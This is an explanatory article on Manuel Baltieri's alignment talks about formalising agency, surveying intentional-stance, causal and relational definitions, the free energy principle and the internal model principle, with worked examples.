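# Manuel Baltieri's talks on formalising agency for AI alignment

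## What has Manuel Baltieri told alignment researchers about agency?

Biologists, economists and computer scientists loosely use "agent" to mean a system that acts on its surroundings to achieve goals. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, rely heavily on the word but have no agreed test for whether a system is an agent. Several groups have tried to define such a test mathematically. Since 2023, Manuel Baltieri, a researcher in Tokyo, has been explaining these attempts to alignment audiences and working on one of his own.

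Baltieri studied engineering at the University of Trento and earned his doctorate in informatics and artificial intelligence at the University of Sussex, according to his online CV, *Manuel Baltieri*. His research has moved between artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in software, machines and synthetic chemistry, and active inference, a way of modelling agents that choose actions by minimising a quantity called expected free energy. He is now Chief Scientist at the Tokyo company Araya, according to IULM University's public lecture notice, *From Life to Artificial Agents* (2026).

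The first alignment talk on Baltieri's *List of presentations* is *A relational theory of agency (and goals?)*, which he gave at the Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo on 12 March 2023. He warned the audience that his picture of their field came from "limited contact" with it. In October 2023 he gave two talks in Oxford, first *The free energy principle and the internal model principle* at Active Inference meets AI Alignment, and then "Minimal agency" at Agent Foundations for Alignment. In April 2024 he spoke at TAIS 2024, a two-day conference on technical AI safety in Tokyo. His *News* page for 2024 also lists a podcast on "(actually) agentic AI", for a series about AI safety. Slides for the March talk and the first Oxford talk are public. His site also lists a PDF for "Minimal agency", but the file is hard to find. For the TAIS talk, the site lists only the event.

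### Goals, autonomy and some awkward cases

In the Oxford slides, Baltieri ties agency to alignment through two words, goals and autonomy. He says that systems with misaligned goals are "often not great", and that autonomous systems with misaligned goals can be "scary", presumably because people can stop or correct a system that waits for instructions, while an autonomous one keeps acting on its bad goal. He also lists open problems: whether something that is not an agent can become one over time, whether parts that are not agents can combine into one, and how agents come to have goals of their own. Anyone training a large model would like answers to these questions, and answering them requires a way to tell agents from everything else.

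His informal definition has changed slightly over time. In March 2023 he defined an agent as a system that acts autonomously and with a purpose, to achieve certain goals in an environment. By October he had added that an agent is "fundamentally distinct" from the environment it interacts with. The notice from IULM University gives a more demanding version, in which agents also sustain an identity, regulate themselves according to norms or objectives, and interact with the environment asymmetrically. None of these versions requires anything specifically human, and Baltieri says he is not looking for a human-centred notion.

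To show that the informal definition leaves many cases undecided, both 2023 talks include a slide with about two dozen systems, from a rolling ball to an octopus, among labels such as "adaptive systems", "autonomous systems" and "systems with goals". One of them is the Watt governor, in which two weights spin on a shaft driven by a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and close the throttle, and when it slows, they drop and open it again. A few equations of mechanics account for everything the governor does, though it looks as if it is pursuing a goal because it holds the engine near a set speed when the load changes. That goal could just as well belong to the engineer who built it.

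Another is the glider, a pattern of five live cells in Conway's Game of Life. The game runs on a grid where each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. After four steps, the glider's shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. A glider has an outline and persists, and a collision can destroy it, but the grid's rule applies to single cells and contains nothing about gliders. In March, Baltieri showed a slide devoted to the glider, with the question of whether it is an agent as the heading and no answer below.

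ChatGPT is on the slide as well. Baltieri had discussed chatbots a few weeks earlier in *Defining agency* (2023), a lecture at a winter school of Hokkaido University. There he quoted Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook description of a software agent, a program that takes in keystrokes, files and network packets and acts by displaying things, writing files and sending packets. He then asked, "What about chatbots?" A chatbot fits that description, but so does a text editor. He also criticised reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Its practitioners, he joked, "(don't) explain agency by (not) defining other concepts". They start by drawing one box marked "agent" and another marked "environment", so the theory assumes the distinction that he wants it to explain.

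### States and beliefs

Most of the formal definitions he discusses draw on two pieces of mathematics. One is the dynamical system, a set of states with a rule that gives the next state from the current state and any input, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, iₜ). It may also have an output, oₜ = g(xₜ), the part that other systems can detect. A simple thermostat has two states, on and off. Its input is the temperature and its output is a signal to the heater. The heated room is also a dynamical system, with its temperature as the state and the heater's signal as an input. Connecting each system's output to the other's input gives a coupled system, which is how Baltieri pictures an agent and its environment.

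Bayesian inference is a rule for revising beliefs when evidence arrives. The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a window in the next room is open, and expects a draught 90% of the time if it is open and 30% of the time if it is shut. If they then feel a draught, the products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for open and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for shut, so the probability they give to the window being open rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%.

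Bayesian filtering repeats this for a hidden state that can change between observations. If there is a one in ten chance that someone opens or closes the window before the next observation, the 43% first rises to about 44% (0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.1). Observing a draught, or no draught, then updates that figure.

### Agency as a useful description

In his lecture *First-principles definitions of agents* on 9 February 2023, Baltieri sorted formal definitions of agency into three families. He presented the same three families to the alignment audience in Tokyo a month later. Some of the theories aim to define individuality or autonomy instead of agency, but he said he would treat them all as accounts of agency.

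In the prediction-based family, agency is "in the eye of the beholder", meaning that a system is an agent for an observer if treating it as one helps that observer predict it. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a thing by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Baltieri also places the free energy principle in this family. The principle is the claim that systems which persist apart from their surroundings can be described as inferring what lies outside them. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) is a recent addition to the family, and treats talk of agents as a form of compression that people choose for its predictive power.

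Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made the stance into a calculation. They describe any system in two ways. As a device, it is a function from its past inputs and outputs to its next output. As an agent, it has a goal and mostly takes the best available action towards it. Each kind of description comes as a weighted mixture of many candidates, many devices on one side and many goals on the other, and each mixture assigns some probability to the behaviour observed. Call these probabilities D and G. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

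P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower figure means a better prediction.

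| Path of the triangle | As device | As agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Changing balloons midway, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
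| The same path, if agents may not switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | device |
| At random, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The gap of 6.85 for the straight run means that the agent description made the moves about 940 times more likely. The detour still counts as agency, even though it is a clumsy route to the balloon, because the balloon is hard to reach and a reactive rule would rarely get there.

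Baltieri says the method makes the intentional stance precise and allows for different goals and predictors. He objects that it is unclear what to conclude when behaviour does not compress, that different choices of goals and predictors might change the result, and that the method cannot separate agents from systems that only behave as if they were agents. The experiments support the first two objections. The method rates the random path 92% "device" although neither description predicts it well, and the path that changes balloons goes from agent to device when the experimenter removes one assumption about what agents can do. The third objection applies to the whole family of methods, but it would not trouble a follower of Dennett, who holds that there is no further fact about whether a system is really an agent.

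### Agency as a causal property

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that a method that looks only at what a system actually does may mistake a non-agent for an agent. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves optimally for stopping the water. They also point out that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to compress. They therefore consider what the system would do in other circumstances, and define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

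Baltieri uses "Discovering Agents" as one of his examples of the causality-based family, which treats agency as a property of the system itself, regardless of who observes it. "Discovering Agents" illustrates this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by going right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time by going left. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, the two figures swap and the mouse starts going left.

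In the formal version, each ordinary variable (the mouse's choice, its position, the reward) has a companion "mechanism" variable that fixes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, and the mechanism for the position is the slipperiness of the ice. An experimenter changes only one mechanism at a time and records which others respond. Further interventions distinguish ends from means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse stands, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. If the choice no longer affects anything, the mouse also stops adjusting to the cheese, which marks the choice as a decision.

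Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change the experimenter makes, a condition few real systems would meet. The informal definition has been used more widely than the algorithm. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for example, bases what it calls functional agency on a version of that definition.

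Baltieri likes that the causal approach describes agency entirely in terms of Judea Pearl's theory of causality, arguably the best account of causality available. He also likes that it can show what one has to include in an agent, such as the learning process behind its behaviour. He objects that interventions in the real world are hard to obtain, that it is unclear whether agency should require repeated trials, and that somebody has to choose the variables beforehand. The last objection threatens the main advantage claimed for causal methods, their independence from the observer, and he ends his list of disadvantages by doubting that they have it.

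He seems to be right about that. In a companion post, also titled *Discovering Agents*, the team accepts that whether a variable is a decision or a goal depends on the overall choice of variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), inspired by their work, makes the same point with a version of the mouse example. The model contains an agent only when it is written with mechanism variables, although the two versions are essentially the same causal model. That paper replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous measure.

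### Agency as a relation

Baltieri works in the third family, which locates agency in how a system relates to something else, usually its environment. He traces it to cybernetics and to Randall Beer, who models brain, body and environment as three coupled dynamical systems. Beer starts from the region of states in which an animal continues to exist. For a mammal, limits on body temperature and blood sugar, among many other variables, might define this region. The animal is "adaptively fit" to its environment as long as its trajectory stays inside the region despite disturbances from the environment. Baltieri likes that this account assumes little and gives the environment a real role. He objects that Beer never formally defines adaptive fit, that things other than agents might have it, and that the account seems to presuppose the agent.

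Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor instead relate a system to a set of beliefs. Their "interpretation map" assigns a belief about some hidden state to each physical state of the system. If the physical changes always match how Bayesian filtering would update those beliefs, one can interpret the system as a reasoner. The beliefs need not be true of anything, so a system can count as an agent even if it is wrong about its surroundings and fails the causal test.

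In 2023 Baltieri was still working on his own proposal, which was to take the missing definition of adaptive fit from control theory. He wanted to use a family of results called the internal model principle. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives their central claim as being that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can counteract a class of outside influences contains a model of the source of those influences. In Baltieri's version, the brain and the environment are each physically connected to the body. If there is also a map between brain and environment, then "we have a proto-agent".

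He thought this would generalise both Beer's account and the free energy principle. He also listed its faults: it might include systems that are not agents, it has no account of causality, and it covers only real environments, whereas Virgo and Biehl allow imagined ones. He asked whether the whole family was "too general to say something practically useful". The last of the next steps on his slide was "Include goals". Their absence is a large gap, because goals are part of his definition of an agent.

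### What each family makes of a thermostat

Following Dennett, Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the "knife edge" between device and agent. One can describe it as a device (start heating when the temperature is below the setting) or as an agent (keep the temperature close to the setting), and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Their formula should therefore return a value near one half, but they discuss the case only informally and did not run the formula on it.

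Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering the heater so that it cools the room. The installed thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, so by their test the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew of the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues admit that this may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as a discovery that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

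Baltieri suspects that a thermostat counts as an agent under the interpretation-map test. Its "on" state can be read as 90% confidence that the room is cold, and "off" as 90% confidence that it is warm. A Bayesian might believe that the room is cold or warm at random at every step, with equal odds, and that the sensor is right nine times in ten. They would then become 90% confident in each new reading, whatever the reading before, and the thermostat's switching matches those changes exactly. Real rooms hold their heat, so the Bayesian's model is wrong, but the test doesn't require the model to match the real room. Baltieri lists this as both a strength and a limitation. Beer's criterion is harder to apply to a thermostat, which keeps the room within bounds but hardly depends on the room's temperature for its own survival.

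The disagreement carries over to trained AI systems. Orseau and colleagues say that the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, strongly invites the intentional stance even though it only reacts to the board. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. Kenton and colleagues hold that a learned policy is in general not an agent, because after training it cannot adapt to a change in what its actions do. They consider the training process to be the agent. AlphaGo's frozen network is therefore probably not an agent under their definition, though it clearly is one under the definition based on the intentional stance. A chatbot is even harder to classify with the causal test, because it can change its behaviour within a conversation when a user tells it that circumstances have changed,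 even though its weights stay the same.

Baltieri has not settled on one approach to formalising agency. His 2026 lecture still compared the approaches and expressed hope for a unified account. But Manifund's profile *Manuel Baltieri* shows which way he leans. His working hypothesis there is that an autonomous system is an agent only if it models the relevant parts of its environment while interacting with it. He adds that this is meaningful only if there is a principled way to say where the agent stops and the environment begins.

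## What can the free energy principle and active inference say about agents?

In his first Oxford talk, Baltieri distinguished the free energy principle (FEP), which is an attempt to define agency, from active inference, which assumes it. The two share much of their mathematics and a founder, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and writers often treat them as one theory.

Baltieri therefore linked the FEP and active inference to different alignment questions. He linked the FEP to the open problems of what separates agents from other systems and how agents and their goals arise. Someone using active inference starts with an agent and studies how it behaves. His example questions here are whether the agent's goals can differ from the ones its designers gave it (his answer is "Probably"), whether its inference and learning algorithms are themselves aligned, and how it interacts with people and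 other agents.

### Free energy

Both theories rely on variational free energy, which measures how badly a set of beliefs fits an observation. Write x for a hidden state, s for the observation, p for the model that connects them and q(x) for the current beliefs about x. Then

F = KL[q(x) || p(x|s)] − ln p(s).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the beliefs are from those that Bayes' rule would give. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The second term is the surprise, which is large when the observation has a low probability under the model.

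Suppose someone gives even odds that a window is open, and expects a draught with probability 0.8 if it is open and 0.2 if it is shut. They then feel a draught. Its overall probability was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprise is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Bayes' rule puts the probability of an open window at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If they keep their estimate at 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), about 0.22, and F is about 0.92. If they move to 0.8, the divergence is zero and F falls to 0.69. With only two possibilities, it is simpler to apply Bayes' rule directly, but in a large model the exact answer often takes too much computation, and one can lower F step by step without knowing it.

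Changing one's beliefs cannot bring F below the surprise, but acting can change what one observes next. Someone who was 90% sure that the window was open would expect a draught with probability 0.74. Feeling a draught would give a surprise of only about 0.30, while feeling no draught would give about 1.35, so they could expect to lower their free energy by opening the window.

An agent can't compute F for an observation it hasn't made yet, so planning uses expected free energy, the free energy that the agent expects to result from a plan. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains that this quantity trades off two kinds of value. A plan does well if it will probably lead to observations the agent prefers, and also if it will teach the agent something about the hidden state. Drawing back a curtain to check the window might be worthwhile for the second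 reason alone.

The preferences take the form of beliefs. In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, says that without preferences an active inference system would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. The usual remedy is a "fixed prior", an expectation that no evidence can change. An animal that cannot stop expecting a normal body temperature has to act when it gets cold. Kulveit adds that people learn beliefs that work like goals. Someone who has learned that they wear a sweater at ten degrees will expect to be wearing one, so they pick one up on the way out. This is one way an agent might acquire goals nobody assigned to it, although evolution or a designer still has to supply the fixed prior.

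Active inference also uses the usual setup of reinforcement learning, with states, observations and actions specified in advance, and expected free energy as the quantity to minimise. Baltieri says that this quantity should ideally follow from the FEP, but that active inference "can stand without it". The method can therefore still be used even if the objections to the FEP below are correct. For the same reason, it can't be used to determine whether a given system is an agent.

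### Seven steps from noise to inference

The FEP separates a system from its surroundings with a Markov blanket, a set of variables b that makes the internal variables μ and the external variables η statistically independent:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

Once someone knows the state of the blanket, learning the internal state gives them no more information about what lies outside. Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate this with a motion-sensitive burglar alarm. A cat in the house makes the alarm more likely to go off, but once someone knows that something moved, learning whether it was the cat doesn't change how likely the alarm is. In the FEP, the blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A cell membrane is a common example of a blanket.

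One of Baltieri's Oxford slides reconstructs the argument for the FEP "as of early 2021". The table puts its seven steps in plainer words.

| Step | What it says | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system is a dynamical system with random noise | assumption |
| 2 | It has a single steady state, in which the probability of finding it in any given condition no longer changes | assumption |
| 3 | Its motion splits into a flow towards more probable states and a flow that circulates among equally probable ones | assumption, with several equally valid ways to make the split |
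| 4 | At steady state, its variables divide into internal, external and blanket variables | assumption |
| 5 | The statistical independences at steady state match missing influences in the dynamics ("sparse coupling") | conjecture |
| 6 | A map connects the most likely internal state with the most likely external state | assumption |
| 7 | The internal states appear to infer the external ones by reducing free energy | conclusion |

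The slide presents the first three as features of the systems the FEP "targets", but they are also assumptions, because a real system may lack them. At the fourth, Baltieri adds a reminder that the blanket "is not an implication" of what came before.

To see how the steps fit together, imagine a marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking. The marble rolls towards the bottom, the shaking throws it back up, and in the long run it spends most of its time low down. It may also swirl around the bowl at a constant height. If height stands for surprise, rolling downhill reduces surprise and swirling leaves it unchanged. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, write this as

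f(z) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(z), with ℑ(z) = −ln p(z),

where f is the average motion from state z, Γ the strength of the noise and Q the circulation. If a blanket exists and no circulation crosses between the groups of variables, the external states on average move downhill on free energy, given the state of the blanket. The map in the sixth step then carries this over to the inside. Whenever the blanket changes, the most likely internal state shifts along with the most likely external state, and an observer can read the first as an estimate of the second.

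### Does a boundary make a blanket?

Aguilera and colleagues tested the argument on the simplest systems that could satisfy it, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled. They found that a Markov blanket with no circulation crossing it occurs only in a very narrow range of cases, which require a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing. Even a system that interacts with its surroundings only through its senses and actions may have no Markov blanket, because correlations build up over time as the system and its surroundings influence each other.

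A device with a memory shows how this can happen. Suppose the window hardly ever moves, and the device's only contact with it is a draught sensor that is right 80% of the time. The device stores the sensor's previous reading. If the sensor now registers a draught, the probability that the window is open is 80%. But if the stored reading was also a draught, the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%, and if it was not, the probability is 50%. The stored reading inside the device therefore contains information about the window that the sensor's present state does not, so the sensor is not a Markov blanket.

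Defenders of the FEP answered in two ways. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that sparse coupling doesn't always produce a blanket, but show that it does if no circulation links the different groups of variables. In the more general linear case that the FEP literature treats as standard, a blanket exists exactly when the product of two matrices is zero. The first matrix describes the circulation between external and sensory states, and the second describes the statistical dependence between sensory and internal states. In a large system whose parts interact only with their neighbours, both matrices are mostly zeros, so their product will probably be zero. They leave it to future work to check whether realistic systems are like this.

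*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), a longer defence that Friston co-wrote, is more confident. It maintains that blankets are rare only in small systems and that essentially all physical systems have them. It also concedes that the FEP applies to linear systems with noise but reveals little of interest about them. That reasonably addresses the charge that Aguilera and colleagues chose unrepresentative examples to refute, but size alone does not remove the difficulty with memory. The independence condition fails in a system of any size if its internal states preserve something about the outside that its present senses and actions do not.

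### Steady states and histories

The first limitation of the FEP that Baltieri listed in his February 2023 lecture is that it applies only to stationary processes, whose statistics stay the same over time. An animal that grows up and dies is not stationary, and neither is a neural network during training. A system may be close to a steady state over a short period, but then the theory doesn't cover its development, including any change from non-agent to agent.

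In a commentary on "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets", Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl showed that a system with a blanket at steady state can infer only what is in its perceptual present. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a severe implication. They write that a system has to leave the steady state at least temporarily to allow for memory, and that the most interesting uses of the FEP then lack the blankets that were supposed to support it. They point out that many active inference models use past information and don't need the blankets.

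Friston's commentary mentions a possible solution, which is to define the blanket using probabilities of whole paths through the state space instead of probabilities at steady state. This could take a system's history into account. Baltieri's seven steps do not cover this approach, and his objection to stationarity would not apply to a version that did not assume a steady state.

Aguilera and colleagues also object that the downhill motion in the argument is an average over all the occasions on which the blanket is in a given state. The average discards a system's history, which affects where that system goes next. They compare the argument to saying that a population of organisms maximises its fitness on average, which would tell a biologist little about what any one organism will do. Proponents of the FEP had already begun to say that the inference appears only on average. Aguilera and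 colleagues reply that free energy is then uninformative about the behaviour of any individual agent, at least in the systems they studied. This is a serious limitation for alignment, where people usually want to know what one particular system will do.

### Who draws the line?

Even where a Markov blanket exists, it may only be part of someone's model of the system. "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets", which Baltieri co-wrote with three philosophers, distinguishes "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". Pearl blankets are tools for reasoning with statistical models, and are named after Judea Pearl, who introduced the idea. Friston blankets are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their environments. The paper's main objection is that many writers have moved from Pearl blankets to Friston blankets without giving an argument.

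The knee-jerk reflex is one of their examples. Neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick, and they can fire because a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon or because the patient's brain sends a command. In a network of causes and effects, the blanket of a variable contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If the brain's command is the internal state, its blanket includes the spinal neurons and the hammer that also makes them fire, so the hammer becomes part of the patient's sensory boundary. A modeller could avoid this by adding the tendon and the nerve to the network, but then the boundary depends on how much detail the modeller chose to include.

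They find the same problem in Friston's 2013 simulation, which was meant to show how blankets might arise in a "primordial soup". Particles move through a fluid and interact at short range. Friston stipulated that the eight most densely connected particles were the inside, then traced their connections to find the blanket. The result looks like a cell with a membrane, but that was almost inevitable given the short-range forces and the choice of a cluster as the inside.

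Friston replies that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same thing in different settings, and that the FEP does use them to model the actual boundaries of living systems. He agrees that no blanket is privileged, but denies that this makes the choice arbitrary, since nature has many joints at which to carve it. Maxwell Ramstead, another proponent, also holds that the two are the same mathematical object, just as the number 1 is the same whether treated as a natural number or a real number. But he regards the FEP as physics, not metaphysics, and thinks its blankets can be useful fictions. He suggests that scientists compare models of a boundary by how well each explains the data.

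Bruineberg and colleagues answer that a Pearl blanket only describes conditional independence, whereas a Friston blanket also depends on sparse coupling and other assumptions. They seem to be right, and those who replied to them concede much of what matters for a definition of agency. If a system has many equally good blankets, finding one does not show where the agent is. Ramstead's proposal is more useful because it gives researchers a way to choose between candidate boundaries, but they would have to supply the candidates themselves.

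### Governors and other things

Baltieri credits the FEP with connecting biology, neuroscience, control theory, reinforcement learning and physics, and with trying to describe agency at every scale. He also worries about that breadth, and lists the question "Quantum systems are agents?" among the FEP's limitations.

He had made the point earlier in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020), which gave an active inference account of a Watt governor, the device that regulates a steam engine's speed. In this account, the engine and governor minimise free energy together. Mechanics already explains the governor, so it is unclear what the new description adds. "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" uses the governor to rule out one defence of Friston blankets, that the real boundaries are those of systems that minimise free energy. Other researchers have described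 enzyme reactions and the Earth's climate in similar terms. Anyone who accepts the defence has to count these and the governor as living or cognitive systems.

One reply is to accept the FEP's breadth and drop the claim about agents. Friston now presents the FEP as a theory of "things" in general, and writes that to exist at all is to become a map of one's territory. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, offer a way to narrow the class again. They suggest that a governor *is* a model of its environment from an observer's point of view, whereas a brain that predicts its sensory input *has* one. They would accept that a system has a model if that hypothesis led to new, testable predictions, and they treat the difference as a matter of degree. This might separate an octopus from a governor, and might also help with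 AI systems, since researchers can look inside them for the model. But the extra condition would then define agents, and the FEP would supply only the background. In Oxford, Baltieri went on to a narrower theory, the internal model principle, which he called a "mini" FEP.

### Language models as unusual active inference agents

Kulveit shares some of these doubts. He told Filan that trying to explain everything with the FEP may be too ambitious, and compared the unfinished mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s. Yet he would like a "physics of agency", which he thinks would improve the chances of aligning AI. He also finds active inference useful for thinking about language models, and thinks alignment researchers who describe these models as simulators or predictors have mostly reinvented active inference concepts under other names.

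His 2023 paper, "Predictive Minds", compares language models with active inference systems. During initial training, a language model predicts its input, as a brain does according to the theory, but does nothing to change it. After release, its outputs change the world because people post them online or act on them, and some of the results may end up in later training data. But the model lacks a fast loop between action and perception. Someone who moves a hand sees it move at once, whereas the model's actions feed back into its learning slowly or not at all. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore consider what would happen if the loop became tighter. In one respect it is already tighter, since a model that runs code and reads the output can correct itself within a task, usually without any change to its weights.

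## Must a system that achieves its goals model its environment?

In Tokyo in March 2023, Baltieri listed four results that all seem to imply that a system which controls something despite outside disturbances must contain, have or be a model of its environment. They were the law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, the internal model principle (IMP) from control theory, and the free energy principle. If the claim holds for AI, researchers know something about the inside of any system that reliably achieves its goals before they examine it. Baltieri drew that conclusion on a slide in Oxford, with the caution "don't take it for granted!" in brackets.

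He trusts the IMP more than the older good regulator theorem. In Oxford he put the word "theorem" in quotation marks when naming the latter, and wrote that the IMP "actually does what it says (under several assumptions)". His slide on the IMP as a "mini" FEP contrasts fully and partially observable environments, presumably because the controller can see the full state of the thing it controls in the IMP but not in the FEP.

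### What Conant and Ashby proved

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in the title of their 1970 paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, explains what their proof establishes. A regulator responds to the state of some system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. In the proof, a regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, so one that reliably produced a bad outcome would also count as good. If several responses to the same state lead to the same outcome, a designer can keep one and drop the others without making the regulator worse. The regulator's response is then a function of the system's state, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

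Conant and Ashby's title claims that every good regulator is a model, but their argument shows only that some good regulator is. Thobani imagines a golf green sloped so that every putt rolls into the hole. A golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees counts as a model of the hole's position, because a constant is a function of anything. A golfer who picks the angle at random sinks just as many putts but does not count as a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Conant and Ashby's result also leaves out how the system changes over time, which is central to the IMP.

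### A controller with two states

Control theorists developed the internal model principle (IMP) in the 1970s, first for linear systems and then in a more abstract form due to W. M. Wonham. In "A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle", Baltieri and colleagues rebuild the abstract form from three parts: an environment that produces disturbances, a plant to be controlled, and a controller that acts on the plant. In his talks, Baltieri treats the plant as a body and the controller as a brain.

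In a small example, the environment cycles through the states e = 0, 1, 2, 3. It pushes the plant by d = +1 when e is even and by d = −1 when e is odd. The controller has two states, and it pushes by u = −1 in state c = 0 and by u = +1 in state c = 1. The plant's next position is p = d + u, and the target is p = 0. The controller detects only the plant. It switches state when p = 0, goes to state 0 when p = +2, and goes to state 1 when p = −2.

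| Step | e | d | c | u | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

From step 3 on, the plant stays at 0 and c equals e mod 2, the remainder when e is divided by 2. The same happens within four steps from any of the 24 possible starting points. The controller's push now comes at the same moment as the disturbance, instead of one step later. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, an explanation for alignment researchers, compares this to a dog chasing a beetle. The dog always arrives too late if it runs to where the beetle is, but it can catch the beetle by running to where the beetle will be.

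Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a map from one system onto another, usually simpler, one that preserves the dynamics. For systems without inputs, M models X if every state of M corresponds to at least one state of X, and

μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x).

In the example, μ(e) = e mod 2. Moving the environment on one step and then taking the remainder gives the same answer as taking the remainder first and then flipping it. The map merges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, so the controller is a coarse model of the environment, but its state stays equal to e mod 2 at every step.

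### Four assumptions and two theorems

Assumption 1 is the arrangement above, in which the environment affects the plant but nothing affects the environment. Assumption 2 is that the controller succeeds, meaning the whole system eventually reaches the target and stays there, wherever it starts. Assumption 3 is that the controller then runs in "open loop", meaning its next state depends only on its present state and no longer on the plant. In the example, the plant is always at 0 by then, so the controller keeps flipping. Assumption 4 is that each environment state now occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. For instance, when e = 2, the plant is always at 0 and the controller always in state 0.

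With the first three assumptions, Baltieri and colleagues prove that the controller models the whole system, which includes the environment, the plant and the controller itself (Theorem II.13). The map takes the state of the whole system and keeps only c. If Assumption 4 also holds, e determines the state of the whole system, and therefore c, so the controller models the environment alone (Theorem II.15). Control theorists usually mean this second result by "the IMP".

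Baltieri and colleagues consider the whole-system theorem the stronger one because it needs fewer assumptions. They also like that it places the controller inside the system it models, as alignment researchers do when they write about "embedded agency". *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) later relates this work to models of agent and environment together. But the whole-system theorem can hold almost trivially. For example, an environment might always push by +1, while a controller always pushes back by −1 and alternates between two internal states that have no effect on anything. The controller models the whole system only because the whole system includes the controller's own alternation. It can't model the environment, which has just one state.

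The 2025 paper calls such a model trivial because the modelling part is uncoupled from the rest. The controller in the main example has a more informative model, since knowing c rules out half of the environment's states. Assumption 4 excludes the ticking controller, but Baltieri and colleagues find the assumption "hard to motivate in practice".

A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, another explanation for alignment researchers, complained that Wonham's version of the principle seemed to assume its conclusion. The author replied, "That sounds about right," and added that the interesting claim was that real controllers meet the assumptions when they work properly. The principle's value therefore depends largely on whether they do.

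### Noise and the "HUGE assumption"

The open-loop assumption comes from a common design called error feedback, in which the controller responds only to the difference between the plant's state and the target. When that difference is zero, the controller receives no signal and runs without input. Baltieri and colleagues call this "quite a strong assumption" and point out that it fails when there is noise and the target allows some margin for error.

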